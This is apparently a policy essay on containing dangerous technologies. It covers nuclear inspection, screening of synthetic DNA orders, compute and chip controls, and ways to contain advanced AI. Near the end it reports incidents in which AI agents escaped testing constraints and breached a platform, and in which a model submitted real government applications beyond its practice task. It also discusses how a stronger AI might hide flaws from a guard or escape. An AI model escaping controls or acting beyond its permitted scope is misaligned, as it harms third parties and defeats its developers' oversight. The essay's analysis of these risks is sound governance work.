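South Africa shows how well inspection can work when a government wants to prove that it has disarmed. It had secretly built six bombs from highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme and had the bombs dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but de Klerk did not admit until 1993 that the bombs had existed. Inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much uranium it had made, and compared this with what South Africa had declared. They found no sign that the country had kept any uranium back.

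The IAEA did not discover the South African bombs. The country was outside the treaty while it built them, so its enrichment plant was not open to inspection. Inspectors did make the disarmament believable.

Routine inspections clearly failed in Iraq, which had belonged to the NPT since the treaty's early days. Inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, inspectors with much stronger powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and most experts considered obsolete. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had been checking declared material.

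Those inspectors had followed their rules and confirmed that the declared material was present, but they had little power to look for anything Iraq had not declared. In 1992 the IAEA's board asked countries to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which countries report on uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. The protocol also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away.

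These powers make a secret programme much harder to hide, but countries can decline the Protocol. The reform gave inspectors access to more sites, records and equipment, all connected with nuclear work, without extending surveillance to the general population.

### Inspection in Iran since 2025

Inspections in Iran have almost stopped. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. No inspector has seen the plant, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*.

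Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). This contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would normally need to enrich it further for a weapon. Since another war began on 28 February 2026, inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

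By November 2026, the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to a statement by the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The IAEA reported that month that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, though this is not evidence that Iran has done so.

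Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only when the attacks and threats end. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* reports that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, also asked whether information from inspections could help an enemy plan more strikes. The problem is real, although Iran has an obvious interest in raising it. An accurate list of where a country keeps its uranium is useful to attackers as well as inspectors, so a country that expects an attack has a reason to withhold it.

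In September 2026, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. When the Council met to discuss the case, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak. They lost because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, but either could veto new sanctions. Baruch had wanted to remove that veto, and the IAEA still depends on governments that may not want to act.

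### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check compliance. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may be a permanent member with a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the original sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian research. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but only learned how large the programme was after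 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

It is hard to know whether inspectors would have caught the program. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing kilograms of material, but a tiny sample of bacteria can grow into any quantity, so an accurate inventory proves very little. Vaccine factories also use much of the same equipment as bioweapons factories. But the program's tens of thousands of employees and large production sites would have given inspectors plenty to ask about, and preparing for visits would at least have slowed the work.

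Governments spent several years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The Convention still has no inspection body comparable to the IAEA.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order are one of the few practical places to check for biological weapons. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of screening in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. The buyer did not get a virus, but the purchase showed that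 laws restricting samples of smallpox did not necessarily restrict its genes.

DNA suppliers check orders in two steps. Software first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff investigate who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A match alone is weak evidence of bad intent, because vaccine developers order dangerous sequences too. The customer check separates them from buyers who have no good reason to order such sequences.

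Gammack complains that the system depends largely on honour. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from one that screens. Free software reduces the cost, and *Closing the implementation gap* describes one tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. But a supplier still has to pay staff to investigate matches.

A few suppliers that don't screen for dangerous sequences can undermine the screening done by the rest. Sentinel Bio funds work on screening. By 2030, it wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

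Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screened their orders and 90 per cent of those caught a dangerous one. A supplier chosen at random would catch it 72 per cent of the time. If suppliers only refused such orders, a buyer who tried five suppliers would have about an 81 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the first refusal led to an investigation that stopped the buyer, the chance would be 28 per cent. Reporting suspicious orders can therefore reduce the risk more than a modest improvement in the screening software.

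The calculation assumes that buyers cannot tell which suppliers are careless. Monrad and colleagues want companies and governments to keep buyers uncertain, since a buyer who knew would go to a careless supplier.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has the most detailed rules, but they do not cover everyone. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the chemical "letters" of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

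The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software. Authorities such as the FBI will receive reports of flagged orders. Information about ordinary orders will stay with the suppliers, so the government does not need a database of everything biologists buy. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, they will have to refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised.

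Laboratories that break the rules can lose their federal funding, but this penalty does not affect those that receive none. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress would extend nucleic acid synthesis screening to the wider market. DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI supported mandatory screening in an open letter in June, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

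The European Union may go further. A law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual global revenue. The law was not yet in force in late 2026, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

The United Kingdom has had detailed, voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA since October 2024. It asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and update the customer's details every 18 months, as Epstein and colleagues explain. It also asks customers to say when an order contains a dangerous sequence and to show that they have a legitimate use for it.

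National rules can have some effect abroad even without a global authority. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy about 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to them. They suggest that comprehensive American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined an industry group whose members promise to screen. A determined buyer can still look for a supplier outside these arrangements.

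### When the danger is an insider

Screening customers does little to stop people who already work with dangerous germs. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory who had helped to develop anthrax vaccines. He had a security clearance and had helped the FBI to analyse the attack.

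Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The FBI had previously focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill. It later cleared Hatfill, who received a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI traced the anthrax in the letters to a flask that Ivins controlled, but other people had access to the flask. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found the genetic evidence consistent with that source but said the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. Congress's Government Accountability Office criticised parts of the FBI's genetic testing in 2014.

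These doubts leave open who sent the letters, but they do little to weaken the case for worrying about insiders. The anthrax belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists used mainly in research laboratories, so somebody with access to a laboratory was probably involved at some stage.

Vetting failed if the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance. A better check might have caught this, but a person can also become dangerous after passing one. Laboratories can therefore repeat the checks, have staff work in pairs and record who opens each freezer. These measures involve watching a few thousand people more closely, and filming the rest of the population would not replace them.

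Defensive research can also increase the risk of misuse by insiders. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the United States greatly expanded its research on dangerous pathogens, which gave more people access to them. If each person's chance of misusing this access stays the same, doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk. Better vaccines may justify the added risk.

### When choke-point control works

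A choke point is something scarce that a dangerous project needs, such as enriched uranium. The nuclear and biological cases suggest four conditions for controlling one.

Controlling an input works only if the input is scarce and the project is impossible without it. Otherwise, inspectors cannot tell a plotter's purchase from anyone else's, and they face the same false alarms as mass surveillance. Enriched uranium meets both conditions, but synthetic DNA meets them only partly, because some pathogens exist in nature and many laboratories keep samples.

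Containment also requires a small number of suppliers. If each supplier independently had a 99 per cent chance of applying the rules properly, the chance that all of them did so would be 95 per cent with five suppliers, but only 37 per cent with 100. Benchtop machines make this worse by turning customers into their own suppliers. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

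Undeclared facilities have to be visible enough for inspectors to find. Reactors are large and give off heat, but centrifuges can fit into a fairly small building or a tunnel. A biology laboratory may look like any other from the outside.

Finally, finding a substitute or making a weapon has to take longer than detecting the attempt and responding. If inspectors need one month to notice a diversion and governments need six to agree on a response, the work has to take more than seven months. It can take that long if a country starts with natural uranium, which it has to enrich first. Uranium already enriched to 60 per cent may need only weeks more in a working enrichment plant.

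| Technology | Scarce input? | Few suppliers? | Visible facilities? | Slow to substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, mainly states | Often, but some centrifuge plants are hidden | Usually |
| Pathogens made from synthetic DNA | Partly | For now, but benchtop machines are a threat | No | Uncertain |
| Pathogens from nature or existing samples | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom's "easy nukes" | No | No | No | No |

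New technology is making it harder to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Monrad and colleagues, who fund screening, report that laboratories can now build genomes from very short pieces of DNA, so checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. AI can also redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in a database. Their response is to screen shorter pieces and improve the software, but they acknowledge that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped and that they might then give it a lower priority.

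Bostrom regards such controls as partial protection, and the bottom two rows of the table support this view. The main reason not to dismiss the controls is that no group outside a government is known ever to have had a nuclear weapon (top row). Computer chips for advanced AI may be another choke point, because few companies can make them.

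## What would containing advanced AI require?

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so controlling access to them is a promising way to limit who can build one. But anyone who obtains a finished model's file can copy it, and developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. Containing advanced AI would therefore also require strong security for finished models and some way to stop dangerous behaviour by models already in use. Chip controls are the most practical of these measures, but their effect would probably fade within years.

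### Why AI is hard to contain

A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted files as the IAEA counts kilograms of plutonium would find nothing missing. Running a stolen model of that size takes specialised hardware, but far less than training it did.

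Some developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that these open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model might therefore be publicly available about four months later. Users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Rules for the leading companies would delay public access to such an ability by a few months at most, unless the rules also limited what other developers could publish.

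Better training methods weaken controls more gradually. Developers measure computing power, or compute, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform). Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. After three years, the requirement would fall to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP if better methods divided it by three every year, or to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP if they divided it by six every year. The table shows roughly how many chips a developer would need to finish training in three months if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

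| Years from now | Chips needed with threefold yearly gains | Chips needed with sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 880 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |

It takes a large data centre to house 32,000 chips, but 150 fit in a modest server room. The actual number needed would fall even faster, because chips also improve.

A law that covered only training runs above 10^26 FLOP would miss this ability almost at once. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to watch more developers each time. A threshold works better for tracking the most capable models, since the richest developers will probably continue to use more compute than anyone else. These developers are also likely to discover dangerous abilities first, which would give everyone else some warning.

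### How governments could monitor compute

Chips are much easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons. Advanced projects are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can deny someone chips, which is impossible with a published idea. Regulators can count chips and calculate how much computing they can do. Finally, a few companies dominate several stages of production. For example, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

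A monitoring system could start with a registry in which manufacturers record each chip and owners report every sale, so a regulator would know how many chips each data centre should have. Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 100 of a centre's 10,000 registered chips were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time.

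Developers and the cloud companies that rent out chips would also report large training runs. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), the order never required companies to run particular tests. One body would have to receive all the reports, because a developer could otherwise divide a run among several cloud companies and stay below the threshold at each.

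Verification is harder, since a registry shows where chips are but not what they are used for. The same chips can train a dangerous model or run one that answers customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. Developers would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that it produced those fingerprints. A large run uses so many chips that inspectors would need to examine only a small sample. But the scheme depends on chips that their owners cannot tamper with, and it would not cover a secret data centre.

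Much of this research is still at the design stage. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that some ideas for governing compute needed fundamental research before anyone could use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question how governments could make sure that known chips were not being used to break an agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dedicated project to develop verification technology, preferably with other countries, since a government is unlikely to trust equipment that a rival designed alone.

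If a developer broke the rules, regulators could block its chip purchases or order cloud companies to stop serving it. Sastry and colleagues also describe controls built into the hardware. Manufacturers could limit how quickly chips exchange data, which would make it harder to combine thousands of them, or a regulator could disable chips remotely. Another design would require several parties to approve a risky training run, like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The contributors disagree about which of these controls would be desirable, partly because some carry risks of their own. For example, hackers would be tempted to attack a remote switch.

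### Tracking chips across borders

American law is moving towards tracking chips, mainly to keep them out of China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Act, which was not yet law, would direct the Commerce Department to require some means of locating or counting advanced AI chips sent abroad.

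Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the draft allows facility inspections, company statements or location signals. Location signals can work by timing. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds of the message being sent must come from less than 200 km away. If a chip that should be in Singapore were in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, the reply would take at least 45 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and answers from another machine.

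The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that staff from Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but at the end of November it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips' location for US government audits, Eastland reports. Basic tracking therefore seems feasible, though it is less clear that it would withstand a determined smuggler.

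The inspection option could be weak. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the concern is reasonable because an owner who knew the date could borrow chips to replace missing ones, unless inspectors also checked each chip's identity.

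Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, because a company in China can rent computing power from a data centre in another country. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November partly addresses this problem. It requires a licence for certain shipments if the data centre supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

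These rules could provide some of the tools for containing AI, but they serve a different purpose. They do not limit what American companies build with their own chips. China also has little reason to accept a tracking system that the United States designed to hold it back. Every restriction encourages China to make its own chips, which an American registry would not cover.

### When the controls have to spread

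Sastry and colleagues concede that compute controls could threaten personal privacy, expose commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power. A regulator that could inspect every large computing job would hold information worth stealing, and if it could refuse chips, it would also decide which companies and countries could build advanced AI.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" recommends that regulators leave small-scale computing alone, use methods that protect privacy, and periodically review which chips they control. It also recommends that they restrict compute in advance only where the risk justifies it, and follow fair procedures that let people challenge decisions.

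Falling compute requirements would make it difficult to keep exempting small-scale computing from controls. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds every year for ten years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^21, and one of the chips in the table could train it in seven weeks. A regulator would then have to let the ability spread or extend the controls to almost anyone with a powerful computer. Extending them that far comes close to watching everyone, which chip controls were supposed to make unnecessary. Gains may not stay that fast for a decade, but Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need relatively little compute, so the problem is not entirely in the future.

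Compute monitoring is therefore best suited to gaining time. Whether that time justifies the intrusion depends on how governments and researchers use it, for example to build defences or learn how to make advanced AI safe.

### Four routes for governments

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the default outcome of building AI far more capable than people in the near future. They compare four broad ways in which governments might respond:

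| Route | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build an international system able to stop advanced AI development, then use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | Race to build advanced AI and establish American control over it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Leave development to companies, with few rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
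| Threat of Sabotage | Deter rivals' projects by threatening to disrupt them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they depend heavily on the belief that nobody will soon learn to control AI systems much smarter than people. A reader who thought this problem was easier could reasonably lower the first rating for a national project. The lock-in ratings depend less on that belief, and they rate even their preferred route as a medium risk. An authority able to halt AI everywhere would be very powerful, and Barnett and Scher think the halt might have to last for decades.

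An "Off Switch", in their terms, is the legal and technical capacity to stop AI development on demand, while a "Halt" is the decision to use it. Governments could agree to build an Off Switch without agreeing to a Halt. The Off Switch would then be a standby system, like the one Bostrom considers for surveillance. But chip controls alone could not sustain a halt for decades if training methods kept improving. Governments would also have to restrict research into those methods, and von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep secrets of that kind for long. A halt would probably slow this research, since experiments need compute too, but theoretical work could continue.

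Containing AI through sabotage requires each country's projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet open enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Barnett and Scher think this balance may exist while training requires thousands of chips, but it could disappear if projects became smaller. Governments would also have to interpret ambiguous evidence under pressure, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war.

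Barnett and Scher consider light-touch regulation unstable, because governments are likely to intervene once AI becomes important to their security. They are also pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, for example against biological weapons.

### One project instead of several

A national project would bring the most advanced AI work under one government. Its usual aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI.

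Security is the best argument for centralising. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from well-resourced states without government help. Having fewer targets could also help. If five companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance per year of having a leading model stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 41 per cent. A single project would be an improvement if its own annual chance of theft were below 41 per cent. But spies who now divide their efforts among several companies would concentrate on that project, and a single theft or act of sabotage could affect the whole national effort.

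Centralising AI development might also slow the race within a country. A company that pauses for three months to investigate a warning may lose its lead to a domestic rival, a risk that a single national project would not face. But a foreign government might see such a project as preparation for dominance and speed up its own.

A single government project to develop advanced AI would put the country's most capable AI under the control of a few people, who could try to use it to seize power. Companies can also abuse their power, but they have competitors with similar tools, and a government can regulate them from outside. That regulation becomes much weaker when the government is also the developer.

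Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make a centralised AI project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Congress would give an expert board the power to block new training runs. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. A team separate from the project's managers would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and staff who disagreed with a decision could use a protected channel. One model is CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it reduced the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Warnings about AI would need to travel just as quickly, but speed would be of little use if leaders ignored them, and a determined president might ignore the board as well.

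Governments could get much of the security benefit without a merger. For example, they could help several companies guard their model weights and vet their staff, as they already do for firms that handle military secrets. This would preserve competition, which protects against concentrated power but also pressures companies to hurry.

### Could AI do the guarding?

Some proposals would assign containment to AI itself. In a 2012 article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, until people understood them better.

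Under Goertzel's design, the Nanny would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. This deadline is meant to prevent permanent rule, but nobody would have the power to enforce it. The Nanny's resistance to changing its goals would also preserve any mistake in them. Goertzel wanted the system to listen to people who thought it had misinterpreted its goals, but this safeguard works only if the designers build it correctly too.

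Alexey Turchin, who studies existential risks, proposed a "Narrow AI Nanny" because he thought Goertzel's version would be hard to control. Turchin's version would use software without general intelligence to run a worldwide surveillance system to find people building unauthorised AI. The intelligence services of a nuclear superpower would use such software to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, then impose the surveillance. This plan would require enormous trust in one state's intelligence services, though not in a superintelligent machine.

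A system that guards against advanced AI can sometimes be less capable than the AI itself. For example, software can detect 30,000 chips drawing power at an unregistered site without analyzing the model they are training. Before a dangerous AI exists, the system only has to be good enough to catch the people building one, who need equipment that is hard to hide. This is the strongest argument for Turchin's narrow version, though it gets weaker as the equipment gets smaller.

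Guarding an AI that already exists is more demanding. The guard may have to judge whether code is harmless when the AI that wrote it is better at hiding flaws than the guard is at finding them. A weaker guard still has some advantages. It can cut off the AI's internet access, examine the AI's records, test the AI thousands of times in situations the AI cannot tell from real ones, and refuse any action the guard does not understand. These measures might be enough if the gap in ability is small. If the gap is large, people cannot be confident that they have anticipated every method of escape, and refusing everything the guard does not understand would make the AI almost useless.

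If an AI system used to contain other AI has to be as capable as the most advanced AI, its designers must first make such a system reliably safe, which is the same problem it is supposed to handle. Preventing dangerous systems from being built avoids this circularity but requires much more control over people.

### What happened when developers did the containing

An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence on how well AI companies contain their own systems. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not identify its own agents as the likely source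 until 20 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach four days earlier.

OpenAI owned the agents and controlled the computers they ran on. A government watching from outside would normally have had less information, so the delay is a warning for any system that relies on noticing bad behaviour after it begins. The breach also occurred during a hacking test, when a developer has particularly good reason to expect a breakout attempt.

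*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a less serious failure that Anthropic disclosed in October. An Anthropic model was supposed to practise filling out a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

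These incidents show that an AI can get past a developer's controls without being superintelligent or planning to take over the world. None came close to a permanent escape, and they don't show how often containment fails, since uneventful tests rarely make the news.

### What governments can do in late 2026

The United States responded mainly by coordinating its agencies and asking companies for more information. The European Union has stronger legal powers over developers.

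| Arrangement | Main work | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies, designs incident reporting and recommends policy | No new legal powers |
| US Justice Department task force | Coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI | Existing criminal and civil law |
| White House accord | Sets out company commitments on auditors, internal controls and board reviews | None; the accord is voluntary |
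| European Commission, under the AI Act | Enforces rules on general-purpose AI models | Can demand information, test models and impose fines |

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI of any kind.) Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, and its recommendations are due 120 days after that (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), around 12 February 2027.

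Trump also told the Force to make sure that America leads the world in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". This aim can conflict with containment, since a measure that slows a dangerous project may also slow an American company.

The Force has concentrated on incident reports. On 9 October, it called reporting and fixing incidents a national security obligation for all AI companies, but specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At its first meeting a week later, it did not discuss any new laws or rules (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). It is therefore unclear what would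 happen to a company that failed to report an incident but broke no existing law.

Incident reporting can still be useful. If one company learns how its agents escaped, others can close the same gap. But the government hears only about incidents that a company has noticed and chooses to disclose. For example, OpenAI could not have reported the Hugging Face breach during the week before it traced the attack to its own agents.

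The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a memorandum of 13 October gives the task force six functions, including setting enforcement priorities, preventing separate investigations from interfering with one another and drafting guidance for prosecutors. Prosecutors mostly act after a crime, and the memorandum does not establish a system for monitoring training runs.

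Under the White House accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promised to let outside auditors examine whether their systems work as intended. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could provide an independent check, but each company will choose and pay its own, and a company can leave the accord without breaking the law.

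The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and ask its developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine companies that refuse up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below that threshold in just over two years, though the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU, so it may not apply to a system that escapes from a laboratory outside the EU before release.

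None of these arrangements lets officials continuously monitor what the world's AI chips are computing. The Commission comes closest to having surveillance powers, but it investigates particular companies and models. Clayton also oversees America's intelligence agencies, which have extensive surveillance powers. But according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Force's charter calls for recommendations that rely on existing authority.

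The American arrangements could become more permanent and more powerful. The charter allows the Force to continue beyond 120 days or transfer its work to a government agency. The government also runs voluntary reviews of advanced models under an order that Trump signed in June. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In September, a group of organisations called for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

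## How could a system of control become permanent?

A system for containing dangerous technologies could be hard to remove for ordinary reasons, such as staff who want to keep their jobs. But it would be permanent only if every force that might change or end it kept failing for centuries.

### Degrees of entrenchment

People who warn that a surveillance system will be "permanent" may mean any of five things.

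| Degree | What keeps the system in place | What could still end it |
|---|---|---|
| An agency that defends its budget | Lobbying by staff, contractors and friendly legislators | An ordinary vote to cut spending |
| A power that legislators always renew | Politicians' fear of blame if an attack follows repeal | A scandal, a court ruling or a change of public mood |
| Infrastructure too useful to remove | Other services, such as disease control, that depend on it | An expensive replacement |
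| A ruler nobody can remove | Command of the police and of the system's data | The ruler's death, a split among supporters or a foreign army |
| A world order nobody can change | The absence of any rival, successor or rebel strong enough to alter it | Almost nothing |

A self-interested agency, a routinely renewed power and useful infrastructure can all exist in a democracy, and voters who cared enough could still get rid of them. But if the infrastructure survives for decades, a later ruler could seize it. This danger is called turnkey totalitarianism.

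Even a very durable law falls far short of lock-in. Suppose a legislature votes every five years on whether to renew a surveillance power, and each vote has a 95 per cent chance of passing. The power has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving 50 years, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 500. For a system to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, its chance of ending in any one year can be at most about 1 in 9,500.

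### What has ended past regimes

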